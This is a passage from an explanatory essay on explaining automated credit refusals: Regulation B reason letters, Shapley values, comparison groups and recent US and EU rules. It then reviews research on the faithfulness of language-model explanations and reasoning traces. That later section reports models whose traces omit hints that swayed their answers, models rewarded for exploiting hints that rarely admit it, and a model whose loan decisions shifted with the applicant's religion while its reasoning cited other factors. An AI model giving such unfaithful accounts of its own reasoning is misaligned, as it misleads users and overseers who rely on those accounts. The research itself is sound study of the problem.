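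Regulation B's sample forms include a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit, and a lender that ticks the closest one can easily give a plausible but wrong explanation. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) gives the example of an algorithm that refuses someone because of their profession. The lender might tick "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", and few applicants would doubt it. The CFPB thought this would probably break the law, even if the lender used the profession only to predict future earnings. An applicant who believed this reason might ask for a smaller loan and still be refused.

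A reason can also be so vague that it hides the real one. The circular cites a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that CompuCredit, a credit-card company, limited customers' credit partly because they shopped at places such as pawn shops and night clubs. A customer given only "purchasing history" as the reason would probably think it meant how much they had spent rather than where they had shopped.

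A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders who used a credit score to disclose the main factors that lowered it, generally up to four. These may not be the reasons for the refusal, so listing them doesn't satisfy ECOA. For example, too many recent applications might have lowered someone's score, while the lender refused a car loan because of the car itself.

### How the Shapley value divides a prediction

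A traditional scorecard awards points for each factor, so the lender can see where an applicant lost points. A machine-learning model may combine its inputs in ways that make the effect of each one harder to isolate. Shapley values, which Chromik and colleagues showed to their participants, are one way to divide the model's result among its inputs.

The idea is to reveal an applicant's details to the model one at a time and record how much each one changes the prediction. The change depends on the order, so the method averages over every possible order. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, give the formula, which for input $i$ of a model with $d$ inputs can be written as

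$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $S$ is a group of inputs other than $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's average output when only the inputs in $S$ are known. The term in square brackets is the change in that average from adding input $i$ to $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before $i$.

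Suppose a model uses only credit utilisation (the share of available credit that a person is using) and length of credit history. Its predicted risk of default is 10% for the average applicant. It is 22% if one knows only that this applicant has high utilisation, 14% if one knows only that the history is short, and 34% with both facts. With two inputs there are two orders, each with a weight of one half:

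$$\phi_{\text{utilisation}}=\tfrac12(22-10)+\tfrac12(34-14)=16$$

$$\phi_{\text{history}}=\tfrac12(14-10)+\tfrac12(34-22)=8$$

The two values add up to 24 percentage points, the whole difference between this applicant and the average one. The value for utilisation is twice as large as the other, so utilisation would come first in the letter.

With 30 inputs, there are more than a billion groups to consider. For some models, such as those built from decision trees, software can calculate the exact values without going through every group. For others, it estimates the values from a sample of groups. Analysts have also used the formula to divide up a fall in a model's accuracy.

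### From attributions to a letter

To write the letter, a lender can discard the inputs that helped the applicant, rank the rest by how much they hurt, translate each into a phrase such as "credit history too short", and print the first few. But every attribution depends on a comparison the lender has to choose, here the average applicant.

A formula for simulated credit scores in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (Li, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter. Everyone starts at 850 points and gains 2.5 for each unit of credit history. They lose 15 points for each inquiry, 4 for each delinquency, and up to 100 points, in proportion to the share of available credit they are using.

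Inquiries are lenders' checks of a person's credit file, and delinquencies are late or missed payments. In Li's simulation, history ranges from 0 to 50, inquiries from 0 to 10, delinquencies from 0 to 24 and utilisation from 0 to 1, with all values in each range equally likely. When the inputs are unrelated and the score is a simple sum, as it is here, an input's Shapley value is its points per unit times the gap between the applicant's value and the comparison group's average.

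An imaginary applicant has a score of 627.5, and the lender's pass mark is 810. The table compares her first with all of Li's simulated applicants, then with an invented group who narrowly passed and averaged 815.

| Input | Applicant | All applicants (average) | Effect on score | Narrow passes (average) | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 5 | 25 | −50 | 26 | −52.5 |
| Inquiries | 7 | 5 | −30 | 2 | −75 |
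| Delinquencies | 10 | 12 | +8 | 5 | −20 |
| Utilisation | 0.9 | 0.5 | −40 | 0.5 | −40 |

When a refused applicant is compared with all applicants, her main problem is a short credit history. Her ten late payments count in her favour because the average applicant has twelve, so the refusal letter would not mention them. When she is compared with people who narrowly passed, her main problem is the number of credit inquiries, and the letter would also list the late payments. Both calculations are correct, and they explain the same refusal by the same model. Under the official interpretations of Regulation B, lenders that use credit-scoring systems may compare applicants with either kind of group.

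The second comparison is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what separated her from approval. The first shows how she differs from everyone who applied, including the others the lender refused. An applicant who receives the letter has no way to tell which comparison it is based on.

### When two inputs always agree

Even with the comparison settled, the data may not determine which model the lender ends up with. Suppose the lender has two sources on missed payments. Input $x_1$ is 1 if the credit bureau's file shows a missed payment, and $x_2$ is 1 if the lender's own records do. The two always agree in the training data, so a model could use the bureau's file, $f=x_1$, the lender's records, $f=x_2$, or their average, $f=(x_1+x_2)/2$. All three give the same prediction for every past applicant, so testing their accuracy on those applicants cannot distinguish them.

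To work out how much each flag contributes to a person's prediction, the software starts with both flags at 0 and switches on one at a time until both are at 1.

| Model | Only $x_1$ on | Only $x_2$ on | Both on | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f=x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| $f=x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| $f=(x_1+x_2)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |

One letter would cite the credit bureau's file, another the lender's own records, and the third both. Each would accurately describe its own model. But an applicant would be wrong to infer that only one of the records predicts default, because the two predict it equally well in the data.

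The difference between the letters matters when the records no longer match. Suppose the bureau and the lender have both recorded the same mistake, and the applicant has only the bureau's entry corrected. Her predicted risk then falls to zero under the first model, stays the same under the second, and halves under the third. If her letter correctly described her lender's model, she would know which record to correct first.

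The software could instead leave out an input by averaging the model's output over real applicants who share the values of the remaining inputs. Because the two flags always match, knowing one reveals the other, and the method gives them equal credit under all three models. This makes the explanations consistent. But when the model is $f=x_1$, half the credit goes to a record that the model doesn't use, and a letter that listed it would not describe a factor the lender scored. The term "Shapley value" thus covers at least two calculations, which can give different results even when only one input affects the model's output.

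### Equally accurate models in a simulation

Exact duplicates are an extreme case, but models can also differ when no inputs are related. Li generated 10,000 scores from the formula above, trained five kinds of model to predict them, and calculated Shapley values for each model. Li describes the models as equally accurate. The figures below are in credit score points. The column for the true formula matches the average size of each input's effect across all applicants, whether it raises or lowers the score.

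| Input | True formula | Random forest | Support vector machine | Multi-layer perceptron | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiries | 37.5 | 35.8 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 37.8 | 41.8 |
| History | 31.25 | 29.6 | 27.7 | 30.5 | 35.4 | 31.4 |
| Utilisation | 25 | 24 | 22.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 23.7 |
| Delinquencies | 24 | 22.4 | 22.9 | 23.4 | 25.4 | 22.1 |

The values differ less than the paper's title suggests. Every model ranks inquiries first and history second, as the true formula does. Only delinquencies and utilisation swap ranks, in the support vector machine and the convolutional network, and their true values are one point apart. A letter that listed four reasons could include all of these inputs, whatever their order.

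Li argues that if explanations diverge in such a simple case, the divergence can only grow with more complex relationships. This is likely for real credit files, where many inputs overlap, but the table cannot show it because the simulated inputs are unrelated. The table also gives averages over all applicants, while the letter concerns one person. Two models can agree on average and still produce different reasons for that person.

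Li also uses "faithful" to mean close to the true relationships in the data. By that standard, the support vector machine's explanation wrongly ranks delinquencies above utilisation. But Regulation B requires reasons based on what the lender scored, so a lender that used this model would be right to report that ranking. Li proposes combining many explanations that support accurate predictions, on the grounds that a factor common to all good models is informative about the population. This could help a researcher who wants to know what predicts default, but a refused applicant is entitled to the reasons from the model the lender used, including any peculiar to that model.

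### How a shift exposes an error

Li also proves a theorem about explanations that are simplified rules, such as "people with higher incomes are safer". Such a rule can closely match the true relationship on the data at hand but still be badly wrong for a small group, and the error shows if that group becomes more common.

Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the largest gap allowed between the average error of the rule and that of the true relationship on the original data. Let $\delta$ be the least extra error that the rule makes, on average, within the group it gets wrong. Now replace a share $\lambda$ of the data with members of that group. On the new data, the theorem states that

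$$\text{extra error of the rule}\ \ge\ \lambda\delta-\varepsilon_0$$

Suppose the rule's error rate is 50 percentage points higher than the true relationship's for self-employed people, who make up 2% of a lender's past applicants, and the same for everyone else. Overall, the rule is only one point worse, and the lender's staff may reasonably accept it. Then the lender advertises to self-employed people, and new self-employed applicants replace a tenth of the old mix. Self-employed people now make up 11.8% of applicants, and the rule is 5.9 points worse. The theorem guarantees a gap of at least 4 points ($0.1\times0.5-0.01=0.04$).

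The theorem assumes that a group with a large error exists. Li defends this by arguing that anything simpler than a model must differ from it somewhere, but the difference could be small or affect no applicants. Li also goes too far in the plain-language summary by claiming that the shift leaves the true model unchanged. The proof only limits how much the true model's error changes, and in this example the limit is 10 points, which is larger than the gap the proof guarantees.

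The theorem is about rules for predicting everyone's score, so it has little direct bearing on a letter to one applicant. It applies better to the account of the model that a lender gives its managers or a regulator. If they check that account against past applicants, they will check it least for the kinds of people who rarely applied.

### Different methods on the same model

Reasons for refusing credit can differ between models and all be correct. It is harder to excuse two attribution methods that give different results for the same model, since both are supposed to show which inputs mattered.

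Bordt and colleagues compare explanation methods to statistics such as the average, which reduce something complicated to a few numbers. A statistic is useful only if people know what question it answers. If several mathematical definitions of an idea turn out to be equivalent, as happened with computability in the 1930s, that is good evidence that they capture the idea. By contrast, Bordt and colleagues argue that feature attribution methods cannot all be measuring the same kind of importance, because they give very different results.

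A model's predicted risk might rise with utilisation up to 80% and then level off. For an applicant at 95%, a gradient gives utilisation no importance because the risk is flat there, while a Shapley value that compares her with the average applicant may rank it first. Both results are correct. Cutting her utilisation to 90% would not change her predicted risk, but a letter based on the gradient would leave out utilisation even though cutting it to 40% might get her the loan.

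In work that first appeared in 2022, Krishna and colleagues found that popular explanation methods often disagree in practice. The data scientists they interviewed often used rules of thumb to decide which explanation to use. A lender might be tempted to choose the method whose reasons look most sensible. That favours plausible explanations, as asking doctors to choose among heat maps does, and it would tend to remove the surprising factors that Regulation B requires lenders to disclose.

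FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, got more encouraging results when it worked with Stanford researchers to evaluate explanation tools that companies sell to lenders. Some of the tools could reliably identify inputs that were important to a model's refusals, but no tool was best at everything, and the results depended on how people used them. So the disagreement between methods does not make every list of reasons arbitrary, but a lender has to test its tool on its own model before relying on it.

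Bordt and colleagues think some explanations avoid the problem because they answer a definite question. A counterfactual explanation states what change would have led the model to a different result, for example "with utilisation below 60%, the model would have approved you". If this is false, it is easy to expose by entering a figure below 60% and running the model again. However, the explanation holds only for that applicant, and there may be several such changes to choose from.

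### The rules in late 2026

In the 2022 circular, the CFPB said that lenders could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model was no defence. It added in a footnote that explanations produced after the fact only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to check that the approximation is accurate, which may be impossible for some models.

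The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with many other documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025). Its general reasons were that it would issue guidance only where necessary and where doing so reduced the burden on companies, that it was cutting back enforcement, and that it did not think anyone's reliance on the guidance justified keeping it. It did not claim that either circular had misread the law on refusals, and it described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final". Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, last updated on April 2, 2026, still lists both as withdrawn.

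Lenders must still give accurate reasons, because that duty comes from ECOA and Regulation B, and the circulars created no binding duties of their own. The rule against ticking the closest box comes from the commentary on Regulation B, which the CFPB had quoted. Lenders no longer have the agency's explicit statement that these requirements rule out some models, or its warning to check after-the-fact explanations. Because the CFPB is doing less enforcement, more depends on state attorneys general, other federal regulators and private lawsuits.

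The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself in a final rule of April 2026, which took effect on July 21, 2026, according to Mondaq's *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* does not list the notice of reasons among the rule's core changes. The main change is that Regulation B no longer treats a neutral-looking practice as discrimination just because it harms one group more than another. A letter that truthfully gives an applicant's profession as a reason for refusal is therefore less useful than before for challenging the lender under ECOA, unless the applicant can show that the lender deliberately used profession as a stand-in for something like race or sex.

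Colorado is adding a different kind of protection. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from January 1, 2027, banks will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers. They must also show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan or account, and give them a way to correct mistakes.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on explanations of credit assessments in case C-203/22. A mobile-phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. EU data-protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that the company must explain, in an intelligible way, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, and that providing a complex formula is not enough. It might be enough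 to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the company says this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The Act set a start date of August 2, 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, until December 2, 2027 in the case of credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those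 duties, so it is arguable whether applicants can already rely on it. But a system's high-risk status depends on the postponed provisions, so the later date is the safer assumption.

### Whether an imperfect reason is worth having

In *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"* (2023), Boris Babic and Glenn Cohen object to explaining opaque models after the fact. Nicholson Price summarizes their argument in a 2025 Jotwell review. Babic and Cohen call such explanations "insincere" because they offer a reason the system might have used, with no guarantee that it did. They argue that no guarantee is possible, because people want explanations for models that are too complicated to understand, and any explanation simple enough to understand must differ from the model.

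In one hypothetical example, a law school uses a model to decide admissions. A rejected candidate who receives a merely plausible reason does not know what to change before applying again. Candidates who compare their explanations may suspect that the school used different rules for different people, and trust it less. Nobody can tell from an unreliable explanation whether the real rule is racist or sexist.

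Part of this argument applies less well to Shapley values, which don't replace the model with a simpler one. When the software calculates them exactly, they add up to the whole difference between the model's prediction for the applicant and its average for the comparison group. But a few numbers still leave out how the inputs interact, and the applicant may treat them as instructions. In the utilisation example, a letter that correctly named utilisation would not tell the applicant that going from 95% to 90% was useless, and Regulation B does not require the lender to add this.

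One can reply that an imperfect reason still lets people contest a decision. Suppose a letter lists late payments as the third reason for refusal when they should have come first, and the applicant has never paid late. She can tell that something is wrong and have the record corrected, so the wrong order does her no harm. Helping applicants correct such errors was one of Congress's purposes, and it doesn't require a perfect account of the model.

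The reply fails if the letter leaves out the factor that mattered. If the lender had ticked "insufficient income" instead, she would have had no reason to look for a false late payment. A lender testing its explanations should therefore worry more about missing factors than about factors in the wrong order. By this measure, the swaps in Li's simulation are mostly harmless, but the choice of comparison group is harmful because it removed ten late payments from the imaginary applicant's letter.

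Colorado's approach covers some of these failures. A customer who can see all the data may find the false late payment even if the bank's explanation doesn't mention it. But the customer can't find an objectionable rule by looking at the data. Someone refused because of their profession would see it correctly recorded among many other entries, and couldn't tell that it caused the refusal. To find that out, someone with access to the model would have to change only the profession and check whether the decision changed.

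Babic and Cohen propose using models that people can understand directly where fair procedure is at stake, and accepting opaque ones where performance matters more, as it may in medicine. Lenders may lose little performance by using simple models, since Li notes that ones such as logistic regression remain competitive in credit scoring and are still widely used. A simple model can also be explained exactly, not just approximately. But the lender still has to choose which of two matching records the model should use and whom to compare an applicant with. The formula that scored the imaginary applicant at 627.5 has only four inputs and anyone can read it, yet the main reason for refusing her was either a short history or too many inquiries, depending on the comparison the lender chose.

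## Language models' accounts of how they reached an answer

A lender needs a separate method, such as Shapley values, to work out why its model refused an applicant. A language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, can write its own explanation in ordinary prose when a user asks why it gave an answer. Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, often called a chain of thought, in which they seem to work through the problem step by step before answering. Readers can easily take either kind of text as a record of how the model reached its answer.

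Herrewijnen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a language model's explanation describes how it reached its answer. A model writes its explanation by the same process as its answer, with no access to the calculation behind that answer. Models also tend to agree with their users, so an explanation may just fit what the user already believes. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer, and the model then explains an answer it would not otherwise have given.

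A reasoning trace is more likely to be faithful than an explanation the model writes afterwards, because the trace comes before the answer and can affect it. But a trace that affects the answer can still leave out other things that influenced the model. Researchers have studied how much these accounts leave out and how they affect readers.

### Adding 36 and 59

A language model can get a simple sum right and still give a wrong account of how it did so. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, traces part of the calculation inside the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model as it added 36 and 59. The model used two paths in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the total, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they produced 95.

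When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Children learn this method at school, and it is very common in the training text. The account is plausible because the method works and most readers have probably used it. Checking the arithmetic could not have revealed that the account was wrong. The researchers had to look inside the model, and their description of what happens there is itself an approximation.

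### The hint test

Most tests work from outside the model. The commonest one plants a cue and looks for it in the trace:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again with a cue that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to that answer.
4. Count how many of the traces in those cases mention the cue.

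$$\text{acknowledgement rate}=\frac{\text{switches where the trace mentions the cue}}{\text{all switches to the cued answer}}$$

Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question, then answers C when researchers add to the prompt that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. The researchers changed nothing else, so the professor's opinion probably influenced the answer. If the model's written reasoning gives only chemical reasons for C, it leaves out that influence, even if the chemistry sounds plausible.

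According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They took difficult reasoning problems and added cues, such as an expert's supposed opinion or a pattern in the position of the right answers. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the models' reasoning traces did not mention them. Developers had not yet begun training models specifically to write long traces, so it remained possible that such training would solve the problem.

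In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models with that training, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length is not a sign of candour. Chen and colleagues also found that models rewarded during training for exploiting hints came to use them more, but mentioned them in fewer than 2% of traces.

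### Higher rates in newer models

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions, 300 from a broad academic test and 198 from a graduate-level science test, once without a hint and once with each of six hints. With the five hints that consisted of text, models switched to the suggested wrong answer 10,276 times. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the models' written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often than smaller ones.

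That is well above what Chen and colleagues found, but the two sets of figures are hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 39% in Chen and colleagues' study and 74.8% in Young's. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed between the studies, and that the judge accepted a broader range of statements as acknowledgement.

The choice of judge strongly affects the results. Young's second procedure searched each trace for words such as "professor", accepted any match, and sent the remaining traces to a panel of three language models.

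| Hint | Switches | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You" chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag in the question gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
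| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

For the professor hint, Claude Sonnet 4 classified nearly half the traces as not disclosing the hint's influence, while keyword matching classified almost none that way. Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the trace relied on the hint to reach its answer, whereas a keyword match needs only a mention. A trace might mention the professor's view but then present a chemical argument as the reason for its answer. A reader would probably underestimate how much the professor's opinion counted.

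Chance can also make traces look less faithful than they are. A model may answer the same question differently each time, and if its answer changes by chance, there is no influence that its trace should have included. Herrewijnen and colleagues criticise faithfulness tests that rely on single runs for this reason. Young used the least random setting, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

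The sixth hint gives a rough idea of how often models switch to the hinted answer by accident. It added no text and only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, and models switched to that answer in 186 of 5,976 runs. If the earlier-conversation hint produced as many accidental switches, they would make up more than a quarter of its 650 switches. Excluding them would raise its acknowledgement rate from 35.5% to about 50%. The same correction would raise the professor hint's rate only from 54% to 59%. The estimate is crude because moving the answer may have had some effect of its own, but it suggests that the lowest figure in the table is too low.

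A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this to mean that models recognise the hint and then suppress it. But the prompt asked for exactly one answer choice, which gives little reason to explain the choice. Whatever the cause, a user who reads only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint.

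### When the cue arrives some other way

AI assistants often pick up a user's views from emails, notes or earlier conversations, while users rarely type an explicit hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is C". Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) built a test around such indirect cues in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. One scenario concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, with background material suggesting that the user is liberal or conservative.

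The researchers varied where the material appeared and how plainly it stated the preference. It was either part of the user's message or the result of a software tool, such as an email search. It either summarised the user's views outright or consisted of raw emails and notes from which the model had to infer them. The researchers then counted how often the answer took the user's side, and how often the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer. If $F$ is the share of answers that follow the preference and $V$ is the share of those whose traces record the decision, then the share of all answers that follow it without any record is

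$$U=F(1-V)$$

If half the answers follow the preference and 60% of their traces record the decision, $U$ is 20%.

All 15 open-weight models recorded the decision less often when the material came through a tool than when it came in the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. Yet OLMo 3.1-32B had the third-highest rate in Young's study, at 81%. A model's good score on one hint test is therefore a poor predictor of what its traces will contain when a cue arrives another way.

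Some of the gap may be coincidence. Each question had two sides, so an answer could match the user's preference without the material having influenced it, leaving no decision for the trace to record. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only questions on which the model took no firm position without the cue. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

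The type of question also affects how well reasoning protects a model's answer from a cue. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) tests two older families of open-weight models with the cue "I think the answer is X." After its last stage of training, the Tulu-3 model followed the cue on 90% of arithmetic questions when it answered directly, but on only 1% when it reasoned first. On questions of knowledge, reasoning reduced the rate only from 96% to 65%. Reasoning may help more with arithmetic because the steps lead to a definite answer, whereas a model that only partly recalls a fact can argue for either option.

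The researchers also examined 109 traces from Tulu-3 and another model family, OLMo-2, in which the model had given in on a knowledge question. A keyword search flagged two as possibly mentioning the cue, but the researchers read both and found that neither did. A keyword search can miss a paraphrase, so the true rate may not be zero, but it is far below the rates for models trained specifically for reasoning.

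Tests that use hints towards a wrong answer may also give a misleading picture of how often models acknowledge hints in general. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. Its traces acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful hints less than 2% of the time. A user might not mind the omission, but someone using the trace to judge whether the model can solve such puzzles alone would draw the wrong conclusion.

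### Religion in a loan application

The hint test can only detect influences that researchers think to plant. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for factors that influenced models' decisions about loans, hiring and university admissions but that the models did not mention. For each task, a language model read 30 sample applications and suggested factors that might affect the decision. For each factor, software then wrote two versions of many applications, one that made the factor prominent and one that removed or reversed it, and the model under test made a decision on each version.

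If a factor has no effect, random variation should change the decision about as often in one direction as in the other. The researchers tested the difference between the two counts for statistical significance, using a stricter threshold to account for the number of factors they tried. They then checked the traces for the pairs where the decision changed, and counted a factor as unmentioned if it was cited as a reason in no more than 30% of those traces.

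Claude Sonnet 4 decided two versions of each of 2,500 loan applications, which differed in one sentence about the applicant's religion. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 90 applications. Where the two decisions differed, the model's reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one published pair, the model rejected one version on the grounds that the applicant's debts were too high for their income, but approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts.

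That pair is a good illustration but weak evidence, because the model judged each version only once and might have decided differently on identical text. The evidence for an effect of religion comes from the imbalance across all 2,500 applications, but that imbalance doesn't show which individual decisions religion changed.

If a lender wrote its refusal letters from such reasoning, an applicant would read that their debts were too high. They could check the figures, find them correct and reasonably believe the letter. It would mislead them in the same way as the letter in the CFPB's profession example, except that the wrong reason would come from the model's own account.

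Models often cite the factors that influence them. The results tables for the three tasks pair each reported factor with each of seven models, and most pairs show no unmentioned influence. In 83% of those pairs, this was because the model had cited the factor. The reasoning is therefore worth reading, but a factor missing from it may still have influenced the answer.

### Predicting what the model will do

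Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, use a more general test, which is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. For example, Google's Gemma 3 model misread a short piece of computer code in 26 of 30 attempts, giving the wrong range for the random numbers the code produces. The code named its two inputs "max" and "min" but did not use them as a maximum and a minimum. When an automated investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts. The explanation that the names misled the model passes the test because it predicts this improvement.

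The investigator, itself a language model, writes an explanation after 5 to 15 such experiments. The researchers caution that these explanations are often compelling but that many are probably incomplete or partly wrong, so they use only the measured effects of the edits as the correct answers in their evaluations.

They also warn against relying too heavily on hint tests. They cite a method for making models' explanations more faithful that gained 35 percentage points in a hint test but only 2 points on a more general set of questions. When they trained models to predict whether a given edit would change the models' own behaviour, the improvement did carry over to new kinds of prompt. Training models to write explanations in open prose, the form users usually get, had mixed results.

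### Readers who could not check the answer

People who ask a language model for help often cannot tell whether its answer is right, and may use the explanation to decide. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether this works. They showed high-school graduates problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants knew enough mathematics, physics and chemistry to follow an explanation, but few could solve the problems.

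Each person saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement on top of a $3 payment. The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- The answer alone.
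- The answer with DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning trace.
- The answer with a summary of the trace. Palod and colleagues included this because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show their users summaries instead of full traces.
- The answer with a one-sided explanation arguing that it was correct. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote this afterwards.
- The answer with arguments both for and against it, also written afterwards by DeepSeek-V3.

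The table gives the results. "False trust" is the paper's own measure, the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 45.8% | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 46.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 49.0% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 42.0% | 43.9% |
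| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 53.1% | 40.9% |

The rejection figures come from the rates at which participants accepted wrong answers. One can also calculate them from another table in the paper, which gives accuracy and recall (the share of right answers that participants accepted). Because half the answers were right, accuracy $A$ is the average of recall $R$ and the rejection rate $J$, so

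$$J=2A-R$$

This gives $2\times60.4-76.0=44.8\%$ for the reasoning trace, compared with about 47% for the answer alone, 42% for the one-sided explanation and 53% for arguments for and against. The paper's two tables differ by about a point, which is enough to change whether the trace looks slightly worse than no explanation or no different from it.

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people to accept an answer whether or not it is correct. Their results only partly support this. With the trace, participants accepted many more right answers but about as many wrong ones as before. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of wrong answers only slightly, from 54.2% to 58.0%.

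The paper's introduction also claims that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation, yet false trust was highest with no explanation. False trust here is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, so it falls when people accept more right answers. Given 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, participants who saw only the answers would accept about 60 of the right ones and 54 of the wrong ones, so 47% of what they accepted would be wrong. With the traces, they would accept 75 and 54, and the share would fall to 42%, although they would accept just as many wrong answers.

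The sample is too small to settle much. Each condition produced about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so chance alone would often produce a gap as large as the 7-point advantage of arguments for and against over the answer alone. The 15-point rise in right answers accepted with the trace is harder to attribute to chance, but each person contributed four of those judgements, which makes them weaker evidence than judgements from 100 separate people.

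After each judgement, participants rated whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found the one-sided explanation helpful 83% of the time, the highest rate of the four, and the reasoning trace helpful 56.5% of the time, the lowest. But DeepSeek-V3 had written the one-sided explanation to justify an answer from a different model, so the explanation could not be a record of how that model reached its answer.

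Participants accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they did not. The paper's figures imply that they accepted about 84% of wrong answers when they found the trace helpful and about 22% when they did not. This doesn't prove that helpful-looking traces caused the errors, because participants rated each trace after judging the answer and may have rated it more favorably if they had accepted the answer.

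### Other experiments with readers

A larger body of research compares answers with and without explanations. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations led people to rely more on answers, whether right or wrong. Participants also rated the explained answers more highly and asked fewer follow-up questions. But sources and noticeable inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make it feel complete.

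In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide, for each of eight factual claims, whether to use an AI system's verdict or do more research. Half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of why the system was uncertain, and the rest saw neither. Everyone could open two documents containing the evidence.

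The explanations made no significant difference to how often people used the verdict, but people who saw them checked less. Those without an explanation opened all the evidence 83% of the time, compared with 57% for those who saw reasons for the verdict and 55% for those who saw reasons for the uncertainty. Here the explanations replaced some of the checking without measurable harm. They might do more harm where the evidence is a link to another website, since Warren and colleagues report that people in earlier studies followed only 10 to 28% of such links.

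In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. An AI system advised each person on 16 cars, and 75% of its advice was correct. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that people rejected fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

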